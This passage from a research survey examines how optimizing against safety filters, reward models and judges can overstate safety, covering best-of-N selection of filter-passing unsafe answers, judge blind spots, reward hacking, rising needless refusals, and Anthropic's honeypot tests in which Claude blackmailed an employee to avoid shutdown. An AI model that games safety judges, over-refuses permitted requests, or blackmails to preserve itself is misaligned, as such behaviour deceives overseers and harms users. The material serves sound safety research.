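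Their main theorem compares how often safe and unsafe answers get very high rewards. For any reward level t, let a be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let b be the corresponding probability for an unsafe answer. Then:

P(system returns an unsafe answer) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

The first term is the probability that none of the N answers is safe, accepted and scored above t. The second is the probability that no accepted answer, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The difference is therefore the probability that at least one accepted unsafe answer scores above t and no accepted safe one does, in which case the system must return an unsafe answer.

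Suppose t is the highest reward that any safe answer can get. Then a is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − b)^N. If each sample has a 0.01 probability of being an unsafe answer that passes the filter and outscores every safe one, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63 percent of the time with 100 samples and 99 percent of the time with 500. The filter is equally accurate on each answer however many are sampled, but a larger sample is more likely to include an unsafe answer that passes the filter and gets the highest reward.

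This can happen even without a strict ceiling on the reward of safe answers. Wachi and colleagues prove that an unsafe result becomes practically certain as N grows if there is a rising reward level for which N × a shrinks to zero while N × b grows without limit, meaning that safe answers above that level become scarce while unsafe ones become plentiful.

A very accurate filter does not prevent the problem. Another of their results shows that enough sampling will still find the mistakes, however small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are. If the filter wrongly accepts one sampled answer in 1,000 and the reward model scores such answers highest, drawing about 3,000 samples gives a 95 percent chance of returning one.

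In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, searching through more candidate answers made the system less safe because the reward model's errors were five times as large on unsafe answers as on safe ones. Of the candidates, 39 percent were safe and accepted, 1 percent were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates were also less useful. With one candidate, the system returned an unsafe answer 2.3 percent of the time (excluding cases where the filter rejected everything), and with 8,192 candidates it did so 99.96 percent of the time. When the researchers made the reward model's errors equally large for safe and unsafe answers, the rate fell to zero by 32 candidates. More search then made the system safer because the reward model could reliably pick the more useful answer, which was also the safe one.

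### Safety hacking in a language model

Wachi and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and two similar collections. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and the reward model came from the Safe RLHF project. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, judged whether the returned answers were actually unsafe.

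The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 percent with a single candidate to 13.4 percent with 256. The mix of causes also changed. With 256 candidates, the filter had accepted no safe answer in only 1.6 percent of cases. In another 11.7 percent, at least one safe answer was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward.

Every returned answer had passed Llama Guard, so a developer who used Llama Guard to measure safety would have found 100 percent of the answers safe at every value of N. Yet the share that HarmBench classified as unsafe rose by nearly half.

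The increase is modest, and part of it could come from leaving out cases in which the filter rejected every candidate, which happens much less often with 256 candidates. Picking at random from the accepted answers provides a fairer baseline, and the unsafe rate rose further above it as N grew. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the increase was smaller, from 12.1 to 14.8 percent. HarmBench's labels can also be wrong, and Wachi and colleagues do not treat them as the truth.

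The most informative test kept the same answers, filter decisions and HarmBench labels and changed only the reward model. With a newer reward model called Skywork, the unsafe rate fell from 9.1 percent to 6.8 percent as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, while the Safe RLHF reward model tended to give them to unsafe ones. The filter made the same mistakes in both tests, so whether optimization raised or lowered the unsafe rate depended on which answers the reward model scored highest.

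These results cover independent samples, not training. In reinforcement learning, a policy that finds one answer the filter wrongly accepts can learn to produce more like it. Wachi and colleagues suggest that searches guided by earlier scores may amplify errors more than independent sampling does, but they have not tested this.

### What limiting the optimization can repair

An obvious remedy is to optimize less. Wachi and colleagues prove how far this can help. Let κ be the share of accepted answers that are unsafe before any ranking by reward. Let K measure how strongly the final choice favors some accepted answers over others, with K = 1 meaning a random pick. Then:

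|P(system returns an unsafe answer) − κ| ≤ √((K − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ at 1 percent, a random pick returns an unsafe answer 1 percent of the time. At K = 2, the worst case is about 11 percent, which a system reaches by making unsafe answers 11 times as likely and the others about a tenth less likely. This bound does not depend on N, so extra samples can't push the rate toward 100 percent as long as K stays low.

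Wachi and colleagues used this principle to build a method that caps the reward and penalizes strong preferences for particular answers. In the simulation, the method kept the unsafe rate at or below 2.4 percent for every number of candidates. With a much weaker penalty, the rate reached 15 percent at 8,192 candidates.

The method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted, because it has no information about which ones they are, so reducing κ requires a better filter. The method can also lose the safety benefit of ordinary ranking when the reward model favors safe answers, as it did with Skywork. With 256 candidates, the limited method returned unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for ordinary ranking.

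Language-model training usually limits optimization with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when extreme scoring errors are common enough. Suppose the original model gives some strange answer once in a million times, and the cost model mistakenly scores it −1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before lowers its average cost by about 10, although the other 99 percent of its answers are no safer. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half of what comes from picking the better of two answers.

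Bounding the score prevents this, as RePO does for costs by setting negative values to zero. The danger may also be unlikely with current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, and that a deliberate search for high-scoring text produced only small gains. They caution that future reward models might behave differently.

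### What makes a signal hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when optimizing a measure could make things worse. They write it for two reward functions, but it carries over directly to a cost signal and the harm it stands for. The two are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

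C(π) < C(π′) and H(π) > H(π′)

π scores better on the signal but does more harm. If there is no such pair, the signal is unhackable on that set, and lowering the cost can never increase the harm.

Whether the hospital robot's bumper is hackable depends on which policies are in the set. Driving forward slowly has a cost and a harm of 1 per shift, driving forward fast has a cost and a harm of 10, and driving in reverse has a cost of 1 and a harm of 10. If these are the only policies, the bumper is unhackable, because no policy has both a lower cost and a higher harm than another. Driving in reverse ties with driving forward slowly on cost and with driving forward fast on harm, and driving forward slowly is lower than driving forward fast on both. The bumper becomes hackable if the robot can also toss a coin at the start of each shift to decide whether to drive forward slowly or fast. The cost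 and harm of this policy both average 5.5, so driving in reverse has a lower cost and a higher harm.

Skalse and colleagues use this kind of mixing to prove that, across all policies, including those that act at random, a signal is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as harm does, or if either measure gives all policies the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the signal does not remove this limit. But for any finite set of policies, there is always an imperfect but useful signal that is unhackable, though it may not be the one the designers have.

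This strict definition counts a signal as hackable even if training would never find the troublesome policies, or if the difference in harm is tiny. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable signal is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. They recommend treating learned rewards as a way to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

The definition also excludes cases where a score badly overstates safety even though training has done no damage. When the hospital robot switched from driving forward fast to driving in reverse, its compliance score improved by 90 percent, but safety did not improve. Because harm didn't rise either, the change doesn't count as hacking. It also wouldn't count under a later definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains,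 depends on whether the optimized policy does worse than the one it started from.

### When the overstatement is small

A signal's accuracy helps most on the behavior that training selects. In the regression example, raising the correlation between signal and harm from 0.71 to 0.95 cut the overstatement from 15 points to 3. In the blind-spot example, a correlation of 0.99 helped little because the errors were concentrated among the best scores. So a signal's accuracy on ordinary behavior is weak evidence of its accuracy on the behavior that training selects. Osei's cleaning world is an exception because its cost was provably exact for every policy the robot could learn.

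Weak optimization also keeps the gap small. Choosing between two robots instead of 20 would lower the winner's measured cost by an average of 2.8 points instead of 9.3. In the safety-hacking example, where unsafe answers that beat every safe one have a probability of 0.01, the bound at four samples is only about 4 percent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a measure that would lead a sufficiently capable optimizer to catastrophe can still improve outcomes if the optimizer's abilities are limited enough. It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, though, because the trained-against score keeps improving whether or not outcomes do.

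Errors matter less when a policy gains nothing by exploiting them. Suppose the hospital robot's bumper covered the whole robot but randomly failed to register one contact in ten. A robot that registered the limit of two contacts per shift would touch about 2.2 people. It couldn't make the failures more frequent by driving differently, so training couldn't widen the gap between registered and actual contacts, and the engineers could correct for it by lowering the limit to 1.8. The real bumper misses contacts only at the back, so the robot can make missed contacts more frequent by driving in reverse.

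Kwa and colleagues prove that optimizing a reward more strongly raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper bound, the reward's error is independent of the true value, and extreme errors are rare enough. But they expect that real errors won't be independent of the true value.

Developers can check whether reward and error are linked before they scale up a search. Wachi and colleagues propose comparing how often safe and unsafe accepted answers reach high rewards. If unsafe answers dominate at the top, the system is at risk of selecting them. The filter can't supply the labels for this comparison because it has already scored all these answers as safe, so the developer needs people or a different judge to find the unsafe ones.

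## Experiments that train on one safety signal and measure with another

To measure the overstatement in practice, researchers train a policy on one signal and score it with another signal not used in training.

### A large reward model in place of the truth

Human judgments would make a good second signal, but they are expensive, and tracking a policy through training takes many of them. In their 2022 experiments at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored it with the gold model throughout training. The scores measured the general quality of answers rather than their safety, but the same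 design works for a safety judge.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes n answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest. There the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d (α − β d)

For reinforcement learning, the curve was:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting model, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors bring it back down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. At about 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain has fallen to 0.75. It would reach zero at d = 4. The proxy's score rises roughly in a straight line throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see no sign of the peak.

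Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more training labels raised the peak gold score and made the later decline smaller. In their setup, a penalty on KL divergence helped no more than stopping earlier would have. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

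They also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh labels between rounds of optimization. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same amount of optimization over k rounds adds β d log k to the final gold score. This gives some support to Safe RLHF's practice of collecting new labels in each of its three rounds. The extra rounds don't reduce the part of the error that α captures, which comes from ordinary noise in the proxy.

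The gold model is also only a stand-in for what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and people's preferences. The proxies share the gold model's architecture and were trained on its labels, so they may agree with it more than a real reward model would agree with real people.

Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that, like SafeDPO, use no separate reward model.

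Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 percent. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form of the rule is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

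Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests when to stop optimizing. The KL divergence a developer can allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, this means that a developer with 500 times as many labels can choose among roughly 500 times as many answers. They tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to try.

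### Learned costs checked against a known cost

In a simulator, researchers can hide the true cost from the learner and still use it to score the result. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) used a script with access to the true cost to label stretches of a robot's behavior as safe or unsafe. A neural network learned a cost from those labels, and a Lagrangian algorithm trained the robot to limit the learned cost.

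The labeling rule biases the network toward classifying states as unsafe. A stretch is labeled unsafe if the robot does anything unsafe in it, and the network then classifies a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. An unsafe state can never appear in a safe stretch, but a harmless one can appear mostly in unsafe stretches, such as a corridor that the robot happens to use mostly in stretches where it does something unsafe elsewhere. The ideal learned cost therefore never understates the true cost. Assuming perfect labels that cover every state, Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that satisfies the learned constraint also satisfies the true one.

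In practice the match was close. The table gives the true cost per episode on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Task | Limit | Robot trained on the true cost | Robot trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 40 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car, reaching goals | 40 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 35 | 26.1 | 30.5 |
| Car, pushing a box | 35 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

The comparison slightly favors the true cost, because its column shows the best run and the last column averages six runs. Even so, three of the four robots trained on the learned cost stayed within the true limit. The fourth exceeded it by about as much as the robot trained on the true cost did.

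Part of the explanation may be that the network kept receiving new labels, since the method collects feedback whenever the robot encounters unfamiliar situations. But the learned cost also worked without new labels. Chirra and colleagues froze the cost learned with the simple point robot and used it to train the four-legged Doggo from scratch. Doggo's true cost averaged 37 against a limit of 40, compared with 41 when it trained on the true cost. It also earned 17 percent less reward, which is consistent with the learned cost being somewhat cautious.

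These four tasks needed a label for every step, which would be hard to get from people, and the script that supplied the labels never made a mistake. The "true" cost is also only the simulator's rule, so the results show that a network can learn a stated cost well, but not whether that cost captures the harm.

Learning a cost function from comparisons can produce the opposite error, underestimating the true cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* starts from the fact that comparisons show which of two episodes is worse but not by how much. A few episodes often have very high true costs, because one collision tends to lead to more. Suppose nine episodes in ten have a true cost of 10 and the tenth has a true cost of 250. The average is 34, well over a limit of 25. A learned cost function that assigns 60 instead of 250 to the bad episodes still ranks every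 pair correctly, but its average is 15, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

The paper's remedy changes Safe RLHF's loss to push the cost of an unsafe example above a margin δ instead of just above zero. The paper proves that unsafe episodes then get higher costs than they would without the margin, and reports that policies trained this way meet the true requirements better than earlier methods. The proof doesn't guarantee that the learned average will equal the true one. Somebody still has to choose δ, and a large enough value would make the policy needlessly cautious.

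*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses a messier kind of feedback, in which simulated annotators want different things from the robot but share one idea of safety. Across six environments, policies that used the safety signal learned from this feedback had much lower true safety costs than policies trained on the task alone, and did the task about as well as an oracle. This shows that the learned signal carries information about harm. The results are less informative about overstatement, because measuring it would require comparing the costs the signal predicted with the costs that followed.

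### Harm that a safety judge confidently passes

Language models have no ground-truth measure of harm, so testing them this way depends on a second judge. The most detailed study of this kind is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes/no question, such as whether a response is harmful, with a probability instead of text. Developers often let a cheap judge like this decide the cases in which it is confident and send the rest to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues count Jev as confident if it gives either answer a probability of at least 93 percent. The blind spot consists of harmful responses that Jev confidently labels safe, because they never reach the stronger model.

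They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with Jev supplying the reward. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability of harm. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses during training but never influenced it. With these reference judges deciding what is harmful, the study tracks two quantities:

missed share = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all harmful responses

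missed amount = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all responses to harmful prompts

The paper calls them the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate. The missed amount is close to H − C, the harm that the training signal misses. The missed share is that amount as a fraction of the harm that remains, so it can rise while the amount shrinks.

This happened in the main run between the first 50 training steps and the second half of training. The missed amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of responses to harmful prompts, while the missed share rose from 14 to 18 percent. Training had reduced the harm that Jev detected a little faster than the harm it missed. According to Qwen3Guard's labels, the missed amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. The missed share rose in nine of the 11.

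Lee and colleagues then changed only the reward. Instead of the probability, the model received 1 if Jev's estimated probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. The table compares the Llama runs, using Qwen3Guard's labels. The last column shows the improvement a developer would see if they could not see anything in Jev's blind spot.

| Reward from Jev | Harmful responses | Missed amount | Missed share | Fall in all harm | Fall in harm outside the blind spot |
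|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% | 71% | 78% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% | 4% | 14% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% | 36% | 51% |

With the probability reward, the blind spot made the improvement look slightly larger than it was. With the yes/no reward, the amount the judge missed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and the blind spot hid a much larger part of what was happening. All four runs used the same judge, so the judge's accuracy alone does not determine how much a score overstates safety.

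HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, would not have revealed the difference. Before training, Llama complied with 28.7 percent of its requests. After training with the yes/no reward, it complied with 16.3 and 16.7 percent, hardly more than the 15.3 percent in the second probability run. Lee and colleagues say that a team relying on benchmarks would have accepted the yes/no reward. That is a little too strong, since Llama did slightly worse on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, than before training, but the difference was small enough to overlook.

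The benchmark scores also fluctuated during training. In one run, which used yes/no verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on harmful prompts, HarmBench compliance was 73 percent at step 100, 2 percent at step 200 and 8 percent at the end. If a team used HarmBench scores to choose which checkpoint to release, the benchmark would no longer be a held-out measure.

It is unclear why the yes/no reward did worse. The training algorithm learns by comparing eight responses to the same prompt, and learns nothing if all eight get the same reward. All eight rewards were the same for 92 percent of harmful prompts under the yes/no reward, compared with 70 to 75 percent under the probability reward. The remaining training signals were also much larger under the yes/no reward. Both differences could make training cruder, but neither directly explains why harm would concentrate in the blind spot.

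Lee and colleagues looked for a pattern afterward and found that the rise was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. On other prompts it was about 1 point. Only a tenth of the harmful prompts were about health, so the other nine tenths still contributed more than 60 percent of the total rise. The second reference judge's scores showed no significant change on health prompts.

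### How far to trust the reference judges

All of these figures depend on judges that may have their own blind spots. Before training anything, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 responses that people had labeled harmful, and it confidently passed 30 of them. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of the same 30, and WildGuard passed 16. If Llama Guard's errors had been unrelated to Jev's, it would have passed about three of them. A team that trained on one of these judges and measured with another would therefore miss about half of the first judge's blind spots.

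The two reference judges gave the most different results when WildGuard replaced Jev as the source of the reward. The missed amount stayed flat at about 0.2 percent by Qwen3Guard's labels, but by gpt-oss's labels it rose in both runs and more than doubled in one, from 0.95 to 2.01 percent. Late in that run, the rate of harmful responses was 0.4 percent by Qwen3Guard's labels, while gpt-oss's labels imply about 3 percent.

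Most of the disputed responses opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. StrongREJECT scores ended higher than the untrained model's in both runs, which supports the gpt-oss results. If Lee and colleagues had used only Qwen3Guard, this reward would have looked like the safest in the study. However, no human has checked these responses, so gpt-oss may have overestimated the harm.

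Judging by human labels, Qwen3Guard did overstate the missed harm in the Jev runs, by a factor of seven to nine. Two annotators labeled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that used the probability reward with a stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model. Sixty were responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for eight of those 60, or 13 percent, and for two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe.

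That factor is also unreliable. Cohen's kappa for the annotators' agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, one designated annotator's answer was used. If a response counts as harmful when either annotator called it harmful, a third of the 60 were harmful and the overstatement is about threefold. If both annotators must call it harmful, none of the confident misses was harmful.

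The audit also found harm that both automated judges had missed. Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed received a final label of harmful, including two of the 98 that Qwen3Guard had also called safe. Responses that both judges passed are so common that even a harm rate of about 0.1 percent amounts, by a rough calculation, to about as much harm as people confirmed among the misses that Qwen3Guard called unsafe. Each side of that comparison rests on two responses, so it is only weak evidence that a reference judge can overstate one part of the missed harm and overlook another.

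More capable judges did no better on the ten. The gpt-4o-mini model caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. The best models might share the blind spot, or the ten might be borderline cases on which the judges' view is as defensible as the annotators'. Given how poorly the annotators agreed with one another, the second explanation is at least as plausible.

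The comparison between the two kinds of reward still holds if Qwen3Guard exaggerates by about the same factor throughout. The audit can't confirm that it does, because all 200 responses came from the last 50 steps of training.

### Two rewards under five judges

*ShallowDefend* compares a reward that comes from a judge with one that involves no judge. Its models write a line on what the user seems to want, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Under the external reward, the HarmBench classifier judges whether the reply is safe. Under the self-verified reward, a simple rule checks whether the decision line refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones. The rule needs no judge because the researchers built each training conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless.

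The self-verified reward does not check the content of the reply, only that one exists, so a model could cheat by writing "refuse" and then helping anyway. The outside judges saw only the reply, so cheating would have lowered the model's safety scores, but there is no sign that this happened. Even an untrained model gave safe replies when the researchers forced it to begin with a decision to refuse, so the decision seems to influence the reply.

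One of the paper's five held-out judges was the HarmBench classifier, so only four were independent of the external reward. The table shows the share of safe replies, averaged over five benchmarks of multi-turn attacks. The last column shows the best competing method for Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Llama, self-verified | Llama, external | Qwen3, self-verified | Qwen3, external | Qwen3, best competitor |
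|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 92.8 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 92.6 | 89.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.2 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 88.0 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 92.9 | 93.6 | 91.5 | 83.7 | 85.4 |

The paper's case for the self-verified reward depends on the Qwen3 results, where it beat the external reward under every judge. On Llama, the external reward did better under every judge. If training against the HarmBench classifier had mainly taught the models to exploit that classifier, the external reward should have scored well under it and worse under the other judges on both models.

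Even on Qwen3, the evidence for exploitation is weak. The external reward led the best competitor by 2.8 points under both its own training judge and StrongREJECT, and by 2.5 under Llama Guard 3. It trailed only under Qwen3Guard. These leads are more informative than the scores themselves, because some judges are stricter with every model. The external reward's score dropped from 92.6 to 83.7 between two judges, but the best competitor's score dropped too, so the drop is not by itself evidence of a large overstatement.

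The five judges agreed only moderately on individual conversations, so a ranking that holds under all of them deserves some confidence, even though such judges make some of the same mistakes.

### When the signal rewards needless refusals

A safety judge gives a refusal the highest score whether or not the request was harmful. In *ShallowDefend*, the untrained Qwen3 model refused 16 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After training, it refused 57 percent with the self-verified reward and 43 percent with the external one, though both rewards penalized refusing harmless requests. In the Jev study, Qwen2.5's refusal rate on a similar test rose from 18 percent to 48 and 77 percent in the two probability runs. Part of the measured gain in safety therefore came from the models refusing more often in general, which none of the safety judges could penalize.

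Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) focused on this kind of failure in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of four sizes to answer benign and risky questions about images, using automatic rewards that were easy to compute. A much larger model, which had no part in training on these questions, then judged whether each answer had improved. The simplest reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favored refusing. In the smallest model, the reward rose while the judged quality fell by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and the judge classed 43 percent of the answers as reward hacking.

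Larger models did this less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 18 percent, and 55 percent of its answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. A better reward helped more than size. When Yao and colleagues added a check for keywords from a reference answer, average quality ended above the starting point at every model size, though by only 0.01 points in one case. They also added a check for keywords describing the image, but models can mention a visual detail without having found it in the image, and in the smallest model this check raised the hacking rate from 25.5 to 27.7 percent.

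Yao and colleagues also found that, in several settings, hacking was more common among answers whose reward had gone up during training than among all answers. This is stronger evidence than a high overall rate because it links the failures to the gains in reward, not just to weaknesses the model already had. However, the judge came from the same family as the models it graded, and the study did not check it against human labels.

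### A flaw that training never found

Training can also fail to exploit a serious flaw in a judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only reward, and compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers. As a check on the method, the researchers built a judge that accepted any solution, right or wrong, that lacked the customary box around its final result. Training began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such solutions.

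They also ran the same faulty judge with a policy not seeded with the behavior. It produced only five unboxed solutions in 76,800 attempts, and the exploitation never started. A held-out measure would have found no gap in that run, despite the judge's flaw. A longer run, or a starting model that sometimes omits the box, might have ended differently. They therefore record how often a policy shows each suspect pattern before training begins, which helps to distinguish a judge that withstood optimization from one whose flaw the policy rarely triggered.

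## Training on situations that resemble the safety test

In earlier experiments, the circularity came from the grader, because a safety judge was used as the reward. It can also come from the test's situations. Developers find that a model misbehaves in a test, write thousands of similar scenarios, train the model to behave well in them, and run the test again. Even if the test cases are new to the model and the grader is perfectly accurate, a better score could mean only that the model has learned to handle that kind of scenario.

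The overstatement can be large because a test usually covers a small part of the situations a model is used in. Suppose 1 percent of a model's work resembles the test, and the model misbehaves in 22 percent of those cases and 5 percent of all others. If training on similar scenarios cuts the 22 percent to 1 percent and changes nothing else, misbehavior on the test falls by 95 percent, but misbehavior across all the model's work falls only from 5.17 to 4.96 percent.

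### Scenarios modeled on a blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of tests for what it calls agentic misalignment. Each test gives a model a strong goal, a job at a fictional company and tools such as email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the employee to stay in operation. Later scenarios offer a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime. Researchers call such temptations honeypots.

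*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix the behavior. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 percent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and did not cover models acting on their own with tools.

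The first attempt was to train on scenarios like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model then kept only the transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which was pretrained before the test was published, so its pretraining data could not have included the test's scenarios.

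Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts cut average misbehavior on the three honeypot tests from 22 to 15 percent, a small gain given that every transcript showed an assistant resisting a very similar temptation. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and strongly opposed to deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted in these responses, but it explained its ethical reasons at more length. The best version of this data cut misbehavior to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1 percent.

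| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (word pieces) | Misbehavior on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

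The larger set of scenarios almost solved the problem by this measure. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one model simulates users, files and tool results to draw out bad behavior across hundreds of situations, and another scores the transcripts. Training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on this assessment.

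Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. The honeypots had revealed a broad weakness in the model before the training, but they no longer did so afterward, even though the weakness largely remained.

### Why unlike training data makes a good score more informative

The last row of the table comes from a dataset that Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice". In it, the user faces a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. The assistant only gives advice, and has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. In one example, the cybersecurity architect of a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains the risks, and suggests involving the people responsible for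 operations.

This dataset of 3 million tokens matched the result of 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios. It also produced the best score on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior.

The same 1 percent is better evidence of a general improvement in conduct when the model was trained on advice than when it was trained on examples resembling the test. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that training improved the model's conduct in general and that it taught the model only to handle situations like the training examples. If those examples resembled the test, the model would probably pass in either case, so the developer would learn little from a pass. If they consisted of advice, a model that had learned only to give good advice would probably fail. If its chance of passing were 10 percent, and that of a generally improved model were 90 percent, a pass would raise the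 probability of a general improvement from 50 to 90 percent.

That calculation assumes that the developer tried one dataset. If the developer tried many, one could pass by luck, like the best of the 20 equally unsafe robots. Kutasov and colleagues say they iterated through many variants of their data, and they describe the advice set as the best dissimilar one they developed. The results of the honeypot tests therefore influenced which training data they chose, although the data did not come from those tests. The prompts were not designed in complete isolation from the test either, because the process that generated them started from a summary of the worry that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests.

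The audit partly protects against both problems because it covers many other situations. But the audit may itself favor the advice data. In the version that Anthropic later used for Claude Opus 4.5, misaligned behavior includes the model helping people with harmful requests as well as taking harmful actions on its own initiative. Conversations about users' dilemmas may resemble the cases involving harmful requests more than the honeypots do.

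Training on dissimilar situations was also not enough to produce a good score. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior on the honeypots was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues used training data that resembled the test less closely, combining documents about the constitution with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but challenging conversations with users. In one experiment, training on this data cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. That rate is still high, but the improvement is hard to attribute to practice on the test. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits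 of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's testing, says that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in two of about 52,000 prompts from the agentic misalignment tests. But Kutasov and colleagues say it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

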